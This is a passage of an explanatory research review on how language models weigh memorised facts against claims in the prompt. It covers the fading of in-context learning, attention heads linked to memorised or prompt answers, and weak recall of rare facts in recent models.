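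None of these models was good at both tests. The researchers then created 12,800 classes by rotating and flipping the characters, and made some classes more common than others using the same Zipfian formula as in the biographies. With an exponent of 0, which makes all classes equally common, the model learned only from context. As the exponent rose, it stored the ten most common classes but gradually lost the ability to learn from context. Near an exponent of 1, it did well on both tests. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but the researchers call the match a coincidence and note that the best value may depend on the training.

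The model did not memorise most of the rare classes, whatever the exponent. "Rare" meant all but the ten most common classes, and with an exponent of 1 the eleventh class is 10/11 as common as the tenth. The model could have learned a few dozen of the rare classes without visibly changing an average over almost 12,800, so the result doesn't show how many exposures a class needed.

The model also looks less able to combine both abilities under stricter scoring. When the researchers counted all possible labels in the in-context test, accuracy at an exponent of 1 was relatively low because the model less often gave either of the labels in the prompt. It could use the examples but did not reliably do so. Tests with false capitals measure whether a model prefers the answer in the prompt, so a high score on the original in-context test doesn't imply that a model would follow a false statement.

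### In-context learning can fade

Stephanie Chan's team stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared and then gradually disappeared, even though copying the label from the examples in the prompt would have given the right answer every time. Training loss kept falling, so the change could not have been detected from the loss alone.

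Making the model deeper did not consistently help. Using more classes slowed the decline of in-context learning. A Zipfian exponent of 1 delayed the decline, but an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing at all. The researchers also replaced the images with groups of token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) from Meta's LLaMA models. In-context learning also faded with these embeddings, and sooner than it had with images.

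A penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning throughout training, but left the model with little or no in-weights learning. The effect on in-context learning depends on which weights the penalty shrinks. Applying it to the MLPs or the image encoder helped, but applying it only to attention did not. In a simpler version of the task, Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, saw in-context learning fade when the penalty was heavier on attention than on the MLP.

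### When rare classes become familiar

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the decline with a model that combines two predictors:

prediction = r · g(query) + (1 − r) · h(prompt).

The predictor g uses only what training has stored about the query. The other predictor, h, averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate r lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between inputs. Training moves it towards whichever predictor has the lower error for that input.

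The error of g shrinks as examples accumulate. With C possible labels and n training examples of an input, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

((C − 1)/2) · (ln n)/n.

With ten labels, this is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. More training cannot reduce the error of h to zero, because irrelevant examples always get some of the weight. With the paper's illustrative values, the loss is at least 0.49 when one of the eight examples in a prompt is relevant.

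For a rare class, the gate therefore gives more weight to the prompt at first. Once the model has seen the class often enough, the stored answer becomes more accurate and the gate shifts towards it. In this account, rare classes drive in-context learning only while they remain unfamiliar.

The researchers tested the theory on two-layer transformers. They swapped the labels among the common classes and among the rare ones, so that the examples in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. This test measures whether a model answers with the learned label or the one in the prompt, which the 2022 in-context test did not measure.

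In the Omniglot version, 20 common classes made up 90% of the training queries and 1,603 rare classes made up the rest. The model never learned to follow the prompt for common classes. It followed the prompt for rare classes at first, but stopped as training continued. Each rare class had appeared about 200 times after 100,000 steps, while each common class had appeared that often after about 200 steps. The experimenters chose which classes were common, so this is causal evidence that training frequency affects how a model resolves a conflict between the prompt and its training.

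The theory does not fit every result. When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, a model trained only to store labels never became more accurate than one trained to use the prompt, but the ordinary model still lost in-context learning. The theory also makes no clear prediction when both methods can be perfect, as in the 2023 experiments. In that situation, a model trained on artificial vectors kept in-context learning for millions of steps, but one trained on Omniglot partly lost it.

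The theory does fit the biography experiments, where strong memories prevailed over the prompt only if copying had sometimes been wrong in training.

### A hybrid of memory and copying

A model that stops following the examples in its prompt may still not rely entirely on what it memorized in training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on 12,800 Omniglot classes, with two examples before each query. They used four tests, shown in the table with character X as the query. In training, X had the label 24 and character Y had the label 25.

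| Test | Examples in the prompt | Answer by copying | Answer from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | 0 | 24, which does not count |
| No useful example | Two other characters with their own labels | None | 24 |
| Label without its character | Two other characters, one wrongly labelled 24 | None | 24 |
| Swapped labels | X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | 25 | 24 |

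Early in training, the model copied labels from the prompt. Later, when the labels were swapped, it gave the label it had learned in training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong character. In that case it was right 98.7% of the time. Without a useful example it barely did better than chance, so it was not relying on memory alone. The paper calls this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

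Part of the contrast could come from scoring, since a weak memory might be enough to choose between two labels but not among 12,800. The evidence from inside the model is more convincing. Attention in the second layer went to the learned label in the prompt, and when the researchers forced it towards either label, the model's answers changed accordingly.

Copying and the hybrid strategy shared this second layer. While the model copied, the two layers formed an induction head. Later, the first-layer attention heads attended mainly to their own positions instead of the preceding ones, and the second layer attended to the label that training had linked to the query. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the model from after the first phase of training hardly changed their behaviour, so the switch must have happened in the first layer.

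The shared layer also helps explain why the model ever learns copying, which it later stops using. When the researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only copying worked, the model learned very slowly. It learned much faster when they gave it the second layer from a model that had ended up using the hybrid strategy. But a model that had fully learned the hybrid strategy did not develop copying later.

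Singh and colleagues suspected that the hybrid strategy replaces copying because copying must match two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid strategy looks for a label that never varies. When they used the same image for the query and its matching example, copying persisted. Copying also showed no sign of fading during the experiment in a 12-layer model. Names in text are usually spelled the same way, so copying may last longer in language models than the original image experiments suggest.

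### Learning speed and storage capacity

More classes might favour copying because the model lacks the capacity to memorise them all, or because memorising takes longer. Nguyen and Reddy found evidence for the second explanation. Their small transformer saw 100 items with labels and then had to label one of the same items again. It memorised the labels when the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to copy when it contained far more. Near this threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights learned different methods.

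In their mathematical version, copying initially develops at a rate proportional to

c₁/N,

where N is the number of items in the prompt and c₁ is the average error that memorisation has not yet removed. If the model memorises everything first, c₁ approaches zero and copying never develops. With more items, memorisation takes longer, which gives copying time to form.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that capacity also matters, but at a different point. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of states, rather than using images or labels. Each training sequence came from one of K ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

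One solution was an induction head, which estimated the probabilities from what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. This also worked for chains that were not in the training data. The other was what the researchers call a task-recognition head. It used the sequence to identify a familiar chain and then retrieved that chain's probabilities from the weights. The number of chains determined which solution the model learned:

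- With fewer than about 94 chains, it went on to recognise and recall them without forming an induction head.
- With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it formed an induction head first but eventually switched to recognition.
- With more than about 7,000 chains, it should keep the induction head indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on how fast the induction head grows and how fast the model memorises. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the model which chain it was reading, which makes memorising faster, raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, particularly in the second MLP. Its value is extrapolated from how long the switch took with fewer chains, since no experiment can show that a model will never switch. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already given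 a similar explanation of the switch, in which a solution that fits the training data better but takes longer to learn slowly replaces one that works on new data.

The task-recognition head is partly "memorised" and partly "inferred", because the model infers from the prompt which chain it is reading and recalls the rest. This resembles the contextual recall of a country's currency.

Increasing K adds chains, which makes the data more varied and each chain less frequent. To isolate the effect of training frequency, researchers could keep K fixed and make some chains more common than others.

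### From class labels to facts

The effect of training frequency carries over best. Common classes favour stored answers and rare ones favour the prompt, as with capitals and biographies.

The complete loss of in-context learning carries over less well to models trained on text. Qwen3-14B still followed false statements about capitals after training on 36 trillion tokens. Copying from context remains useful in ordinary text, which keeps introducing new names, but not in training data that repeats a fixed set of characters. There is some evidence, however, that in-context learning fades in text models too. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested how BERT-style language models identify a word's part of speech at different points in training. Their ability to work it out from context declined, quickly for unfamiliar tokens and more slowly for others.

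A class label is also much simpler than a fact. The image models predict one arbitrary label at the end of each sequence, whereas a language model predicts every token and is trained on the same fact in many wordings. Examples in text can also be partly relevant. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends burstiness to such cases and finds that models also need contrast among the examples in a prompt to learn from them rather than copy labels indiscriminately.

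Bryan Chan and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of task directly. They trained Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight statements about where people live, half of them about people with invented names. Afterwards the model recalled the cities of all four people with real names and two of the four with invented names. The researchers then stated in the prompt that each person lived in Kjheergg, an invented city. The original model always answered Kjheergg. The further-trained model answered Kjheergg for four people, gave the memorised city for two, and produced a different string, such as "Kjee", for the other two.

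Those garbled answers suggest that the extra training damaged copying in general, as well as strengthening particular memories. None of the training questions came with a statement to copy from, so the model may also have learned to answer such questions from memory. Asking about a ninth person, whose city was not in the training data, would help separate these effects. The study did not compare different numbers of exposures, so it shows that training on the facts had an effect, but not whether their frequency mattered.

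The further-trained model almost always followed the prompt when it named Toronto instead of Kjheergg. But in the capitals test, common false capitals were followed less often than rare ones, perhaps because they contradicted a second fact. Toronto creates no such conflict, since anyone can live there. This result is weak support for that explanation because the test included only eight people and compared Toronto with Kjheergg, which is awkward to spell.

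None of these studies tested the hybrid strategy on facts. If a language model uses something similar, a claim in the prompt that Poland's capital is London should affect its answer less when "Warsaw" also appears in an unrelated sentence. The difference should be larger for countries that are common in the training data, because the model has learned a stronger link between the country and its capital. Replacing "Warsaw" with another familiar Polish city, such as Kraków, would control for the extra text.

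## Attention heads that favour the memorised or the prompt answer

Training frequency and prompt frequency might act through different parts of a network. If so, changing one part should weaken memorised answers without affecting the model's use of the prompt, and changing another part should do the reverse. Researchers have looked for such parts mainly among attention heads, and the first results suggested a clearer separation than later ones did.

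### What one head contributes

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes its own queries and keys, so one head may attend to a country's name while another attends to the city in a false statement. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all.

For every position j that it can read, a head also computes a value vector vⱼ, the list of numbers it can pass on from there. If the head gives that position an attention weight aⱼ, its output is

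o = W Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

where W is the head's share of the layer's output weights. The model adds the outputs of all heads to its running list of numbers, so each head's part in the final result can be worked out separately.

Yu and colleagues did this for the capitals test, in which the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London. In its last step, a model scores each token t by taking the dot product of its final numbers with a vector uₜ. The researchers applied this step to one head's output alone and subtracted one score from the other:

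d = u_London · o − u_Warsaw · o.

Ignoring some rescaling, d is the head's direct contribution to the log-odds of London against Warsaw. A positive d means the head favours the prompt answer, and a negative d means it favours the memorised one.

The researchers calculated d for every head on 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4B had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the prompt. The values varied from batch to batch, but some heads consistently favoured one answer. To test such a head, they multiplied its value vectors by a number α, which also multiplies o and d by α. They then kept the two heads with the strongest effects, a memory head in layer 15 and an in-context head in layer 19.

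### Turning the memory head down

Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 had the largest effect. Over all 62,992 prompts, prompt answers rose from 26% to 86% or 88% (the paper gives both figures), and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

A negative α reverses a head's contribution, which has a larger effect than removing the head. Suppose the head contributes −2 to the log-odds of London over Warsaw. Removing it raises the log-odds by 2, but multiplying its contribution by −0.7 gives +1.4, which raises the log-odds by 3.4 and makes the odds of London about 30 times as high. The 4% therefore overstates how much the model normally depends on this head.

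The opposite change was harder. Turning up the memory head raised memorised answers only to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough, because MLPs also store facts. Turning up the in-context head worked moderately well. It raised prompt answers by about 12 percentage points and lowered memorised ones by about 20.

Turning down the memory head removed the difference between common and rare countries in their share of memorised answers. Turning up the in-context head did not, and prompt answers hardly increased when the false capital was a common one. These results may not show that training frequency acts through the memory head, because when only 4% of answers are memorised, common and rare countries have little room to differ. A milder setting that left the two answers about equally likely would be a better test.

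The intervention also increased the number of replies beginning "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440. Of those 57,440 replies, 92% gave the prompt answer, and these made up nearly all the prompt answers. Perhaps the head mainly affects how the reply begins, and once the model has repeated the opening of the false statement, it produces "London" by ordinary copying. Giving the unmodified model the same opening words would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

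The memory head appears to specialise in geography rather than handle memories in general, since the words its weights promote most strongly include "Italian", "Greece", "Brazil" and "Kansas". When the researchers applied the same setting to facts from several other domains, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer prompt answers and more answers that were neither.

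### Retrieving a fact or blocking a copy

A head can have a negative d because it raises the score of Warsaw or because it lowers the score of London. Either would make it look like a memory head, but only raising Warsaw's score requires it to retrieve anything.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tested GPT-2 on prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Two heads accounted for almost 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against the prompt answer, and they worked by suppressing copying.

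Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Multiplying the two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of memorised answers from 5 to 46%. But rewording the second sentence as a question raised the share to 50% without changing the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share only from 15 to 22%. Either more heads are involved in that model or the method failed to find the relevant ones.

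Another weakness of these prompts is that many of the product names include the maker's name, as "Honda Aviator" does. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found the correct answer inside the subject in 62.3% of the sentences. A model can then copy "Honda" from the prompt, where it occurs twice and the false maker only once, so an answer scored as memorised may partly reflect prompt frequency. Dotsinski and colleagues found that strengthening the two heads raised correct answers to a majority mainly in the categories where such names are common.

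### Heads that change roles

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* proposed that later layers contain memory heads and context heads, and that removing one kind makes a model rely more on the other. Li and colleagues, whose dataset of false facts was used in the later replication of the capitals test, challenged the idea that a head has one fixed role.

They removed attention heads from Gemma 2B one at a time by setting their outputs to zero. The prompt contained either one false sentence about a capital or a coherent paragraph supporting the same kind of claim. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the probabilities of the prompt answer and the memorised answer, in that order.

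| Head removed | Single false sentence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 / −0.03 | +0.04 / −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 / −0.04 | +0.08 / −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 / −0.08 | −0.17 / +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 / −0.03 | −0.13 / +0.07 |

After a single false sentence, all four heads made the prompt answer less likely, since removing them raised its probability. After a paragraph, the last two made it more likely. The weights were the same in both cases, so the prompt must have changed what those two heads did.

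It is unclear which feature of the paragraph caused the reversal. Prompt frequency could have contributed, since the paragraph may repeat the false answer. One way to test this would be to repeat the single sentence two or four times and remove the same heads.

Removing more heads at once also did not always work better. With a paragraph in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of the ten on its own helped. A likely reason is that removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

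Li and colleagues designed JuICE (Just Run Twice) to avoid both problems. It selects only heads that push in the same direction whether the prompt contains no false claim, one false sentence or a false paragraph. It runs the model once unchanged to record these heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. In Gemma, this raised the share of memorised answers about capitals from 15% to 95% after a false sentence and from 1% to 93% after a paragraph. Heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for most other kinds of fact. Some heads therefore have a fairly stable influence, and moving a model towards its memory is sometimes easier than the earlier study found.

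### One head with two jobs

Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head can serve both routes. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each and must learn two tasks, recalling facts and copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second head can learn both. When the tasks conflict, the model gives the memorised answer if

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃.

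C₂ measures how strongly the head attends to the subject, such as Poland, and C₄ measures how strongly it then promotes the stored answer. C₁ measures how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy, and C₃ measures how strongly it promotes a copied word. These values depend partly on how many examples of each task the model saw in training. This fits the finding that models are more likely to give the memorised answer despite a false statement in the prompt when the country appears often in the training data.

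The simplified model contains no repeated statements, but they are easy to add. If k copies of the false statement precede the question, London occurs k times and Poland k + 1 times, and the condition becomes

(k + 1) · exp(C₂) · C₄ > k · exp(C₁) · C₃.

Going from one copy to two raises k/(k + 1) from 1/2 to 2/3, so support for London grows by only a third relative to support for Warsaw. That would change the answer only where the two answers already had similar support. In Pythia, a second copy had a very large effect, so either many of its choices were close or repetition has an effect that the k/(k + 1) model leaves out.

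### The second half of the network

Another approach is to follow the two answers from layer to layer. The logit lens takes the numbers at some intermediate layer and applies the model's last step to them, as if the remaining layers did not exist. *Memory vs. Context?* used it on the capitals test in all 31 models, averaging over 500 prompts for each condition. At every layer l, the researchers computed

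Δₗ = log P(prompt answer) − log P(memorised answer),

using the first token of each city's name.

In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The tests included versions with and without the passage of biology prose, and with and without the word "not" in the false statement. The heads that Yu and colleagues identified, in layers 15 and 19 of 24, are also in the second half.

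The readings may show a preference later than the model forms it, because earlier layers may already hold the relevant information in a form that the model's last step cannot decode. Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost nothing in the first 15 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, while the last layer accounted for about half of both answers' scores. They suspect that the logit lens is less reliable in larger models.

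The layer readings in *Memory vs. Context?* use a single copy of the false statement. Repeating the readings with two copies would show whether the second copy adds support for London at the same depth as the first.

### Two contradictory facts in the weights

If the late separation came from a contest between memory and the prompt, a conflict between two memories might look different. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts in *Where Knowledge Collides* by further training GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had a second biography that contradicted the first about their university or employer. For comparison, they also trained a clean version of each model without the contradictory biographies.

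The models learned both versions about equally well. Given a person's name and a sentence that stopped just before the university or employer, GPT-2 XL assigned average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 to the two answers.

The researchers then used the logit lens to measure entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in the conflicted and clean versions until about layer 40. After that it kept falling in the clean version but rose in the conflicted one. The other three models behaved similarly. Late separation therefore occurs with conflicts within memory as well as conflicts with the prompt. It may simply reflect where models turn what they have retrieved into a choice of word.

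Pham and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by replacing the outputs of selected attention components in the conflicted model with the corresponding outputs from the clean one. They counted how often this changed the answer from the contradictory version to the original. They also trained the models on contradictory versions of real facts.

| | Best single layer, invented people | Best single layer, real facts | 30 selected heads, invented people | 30 selected heads, real facts |
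|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best single layer was always among the last few, but 30 heads chosen from across the network worked better. Real facts were harder to change, perhaps because the competing names had already appeared in many other contexts during training.

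Few heads contributed strongly to only one answer. When the researchers listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer and removed those on both lists, only 7 to 14 remained on average for invented people and 5 to 11 for real facts. They also looked for heads that ranked highly in at least half of the conflicts. Replacing these heads' outputs changed at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% of those about real facts, which gives little support for a general mechanism that settles conflicts. However, the search was fairly coarse, and none of the head-level interventions included the MLPs.

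The conflicted models were trained on 3,000 biographies and the clean ones on 2,000, so the names of universities and companies appeared more often in the conflicted data, which could have distorted the comparison. To control for this, Pham and colleagues trained new clean versions of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B on data that gave the contradictory details to additional people. Each name occurred as often as in the conflicted data, but nobody had two universities. Replacing layer outputs with those of the new models gave nearly identical results, so the extra exposure to names does not explain the original results.

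This control equalises how often names occur but does not test whether frequency determines which answer the model gives when two conflict. Both versions of each fact also appeared equally often, once in every pass through the data. Putting one version in three biographies and the other in only one would show whether the model favours the more frequent version and which heads account for the difference.

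### From one mention to several

This research comes closest to tracing prompt frequency through a network when it compares no mentions of a word with one mention. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a word becomes more probable as an answer simply because it has appeared in the prompt, even if it is a random word such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. Such words usually have a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, which a mention can multiply by 10 to 100. Unlike copying by an induction head, this effect does not need the words before the answer to recur.

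The researchers trained a mask to find heads that they could switch off to reduce this effect. They identified 3 to 10% of the heads, and with these switched off the model answered much as it would have without the distracting text. False statements raised the probability of their words more than true ones did, so the effect depends partly on meaning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models. The effect was weaker in larger models, and switching off 2 to 4% of the heads in three model families reduced it without harming performance.

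Neither experiment shows what a second or third mention does inside the model. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined the internals of five models as they processed repeated words, though the task was counting, which involves no conflict with memory. The models' attention was spread over the list about as widely when they failed as in a comparison condition where they succeeded, so the spread of attention did not explain the errors.

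Finding completely separate routes for the memorised and prompt answers would not show whether training frequency or prompt frequency has the larger effect. Suppose one group of heads adds c to the log-odds of London and another subtracts m, so that London is the more likely answer when c is greater than m. Identifying the heads shows where c and m come from, but not how much c grows with each extra mention in the prompt or how much m grows when a country is ten times as common in the training data. Researchers could measure both in Pythia by recording each head's contribution for common and rare countries after one, two and four copies of the false statement.

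## Rare facts and renamed documents in recent models

Much of the evidence that training frequency matters comes from models that are small or several years old, and some of the larger Qwen3 models showed no effect of country frequency in the capitals test. Recent studies suggest that frequency still matters when a model has to answer from memory, but its effect is harder to find when the prompt contains the answer.

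### Arithmetic and trivia in older models

Some early effects of training frequency were very large. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They sorted the questions by how often the first number occurs in the Pile, the model's training corpus. With two solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. The difference for addition was 16.8 points.

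Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but the accuracy of the model they tested differed by more than 20 points between the two. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them often. However, common numbers may also be easier to multiply. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 certainly are, and they are probably more common than 37 or 83. The researchers make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have ruled out such explanations.

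More examples in the prompt did not reliably reduce the difference in accuracy between common and rare numbers. In one test, the researchers replaced "plus" with "#", so the model had to work out from the examples that it should add. Going from two examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the difference also grew, from 18.1 to 38.5 percentage points. In converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the model was always right with sixteen examples, so frequency no longer made any difference.

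Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared the effect across tasks. They took pairs of related phrases, x from a question and y from its answer, and estimated from the Pile

P(y | x) = C(x, y) / C(x),

where C(x, y) counts how often the two phrases occur in the same document and C(x) counts how often x occurs. Their measure, distributional memorisation, is the rank correlation between this estimate and the probability a model gives to y. In Pythia models, it was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for exam questions and not significant for translation. Only for trivia did it rise with model size.

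The measure's name overstates what a correlation can show, because a model that infers its answers can also favour common pairs. The measure can also miss memorised facts. If a model had learned every answer perfectly, it would give them all a probability close to one, and no correlation with frequency would remain.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Recent models have nearly reached that point for facts from Wikipedia, if the prompt resembles the original article. Calderon and colleagues tested separately whether a model has encoded a fact and whether it can recall it. They used 2,150 facts, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, and 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each model answered every question eight times, both with and without writing out its reasoning first, which produced about 4.5 million responses.

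To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the article's text up to the point just before the answer. The model either completed the sentence or answered a question about the fact. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two asked for the club and two asked for the band, each in two wordings. The score on a question is

g = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, which the models took without reasoning. It counts as recalled only if g is above 0.5 on all four questions.

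| | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The researchers used an article's page views as a stand-in for training frequency. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these rates gives an overall recall of about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Encoding accounts for only about 3 points of this 24-point difference.

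The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights. So in small models, popularity has more influence on whether the model stores a fact.

Part of the contrast between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. Suppose a model passes each test independently with probability p. Then

P(encoded) = 1 − (1 − p)², and P(recalled) = p⁴.

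If p, the chance of passing each test, is 0.95 for popular facts and 0.80 for rare ones, the model encodes 99.8% of popular facts and 96% of rare ones, but recalls 81% and 41%. The recall gap is about ten times the encoding gap, even though rarity has the same effect on every test. This example exaggerates the problem because real tests of one fact are not independent. Changing the cut-off of 0.5 left the main conclusions intact, but it doesn't remove the difference between passing one test and passing all of them. Average scores on single tests would allow a fairer comparison.

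The encoding tests also provide about a hundred words of context, which may help a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the article. Even so, a model may produce a correct completion by combining stored information with clues from the prompt.

Page views are an imperfect stand-in because they measure what people read, not what developers put in the training data. The researchers expect a direct count to show an even stronger effect. Their rare facts are also not especially obscure, since Wikipedia is a standard source of training data. Encoding may still be a serious problem for facts that appear only on a few little-known websites.

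Reasoning before answering helped Gemini 3 Pro recall another 20.1% of the encoded rare facts and 11.3% of the popular ones, which narrowed the recall gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. But the model had missed more rare facts to begin with, and reasoning recovered 55% of those, compared with 73% of the missed popular facts.

The models also had more trouble recalling facts when a question reversed the order used in the article. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed that order and 74% when it reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder when the researchers tested recognition by offering four possible answers, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

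### Restoring recall by changing an internal state

If a model has stored a fact but doesn't recall it, changing its internal state might be enough to bring out the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* with Pythia-410M, a small model that they trained on the capitals of invented countries.

Two copies of the model went through two stages of training. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new facts, all as statements. Both then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements was never right, while the other was right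 97.7% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the numbers the model had computed at the last position before the answer. Replacing those for "- Capital of X:" with those for "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3% in the copy trained on statements. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7 to 2.3%. Random numbers of the same overall size did not restore any accuracy.

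Replacement numbers taken from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did numbers from a prompt about a currency (94.6%). The replacement numbers therefore didn't need to contain the answer already, and must encode something more general about how to respond. At the layer where the researchers made the change, much of this was the last word of the prompt. Replacement numbers from a prompt with no country in it still restored accuracy to 73.4%, and rewriting the request to end in "is" worked about as well as the internal change.

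The experiment did not compare rare facts with common ones, but it did test the effect of more repetition. The copy trained on statements still never answered "- Capital of X:" correctly after four times as many training steps on the new facts, so repeating the facts in one form did not make them available in another. Popular facts may be easier to recall partly because people write about them in more ways, including as questions and answers. Counting mentions would not separate the effect of this variety from the effect of frequency.

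The recall failures in larger models may have other causes. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two wordings of the same question in any of their 13 models, perhaps because those models had seen many kinds of question in training. Jang and colleagues also found a weaker failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered the list form correctly 60.3% of the time without intervention. It would be useful to test their method on the rare facts that Gemma 3 27B encodes but doesn't recall, since that model's weights are public.

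### How much size makes up for rarity

A larger model can make up for some of the disadvantage of rare topics. In the study of scholarly references by Smith and colleagues, the fitted formula adds 1.48 log₁₀ P for a model with P weights and 0.46 log₁₀ S for a topic with S published works. Multiplying the number of weights by k therefore has the same effect as a tenfold increase in published works when

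k = 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.

By this estimate, doubling a model's size helps about as much as asking about a topic with ten times as many publications. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of fact.

In 37 of the 38 models, references were more accurate for topics with more publications, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, the correlation was only 0.02. But it scored 0.90 out of 1 for references on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 for those on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. A model can therefore do much worse on one of the rarest topics than on a common one, even when the correlation across all 24 topics is near zero.

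The comparison between topics isn't entirely fair, because the researchers asked for ten references each time. A model can name the ten works it recalls best from more than a million on climate change, while on rural school dropout it has to recall almost a third of everything published. Llama 3.1 405B could recall less famous works than the 8B version. The real works it named had a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the smaller model.

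Smith and colleagues explain their results by how strongly a model stores a fact compared with the interference from everything else it has stored. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit a problem with recall, since a model may have stored a missing reference but be unable to retrieve it. Asking the models to complete partial references, as the encoding tests ask them to complete an article, would help distinguish the two explanations.

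### Documents with invented names

When a document in the prompt contains everything needed to answer, a model shouldn't need to have seen the names before. *MemoReason* tests this with the introductions to 100 articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. The researchers wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every document with invented names and new numbers and dates, but kept the sentences otherwise the same and the required reasoning unchanged. A set of rules kept each version consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order.

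All nine models were less accurate on the rewritten documents. The table shows seven of them.

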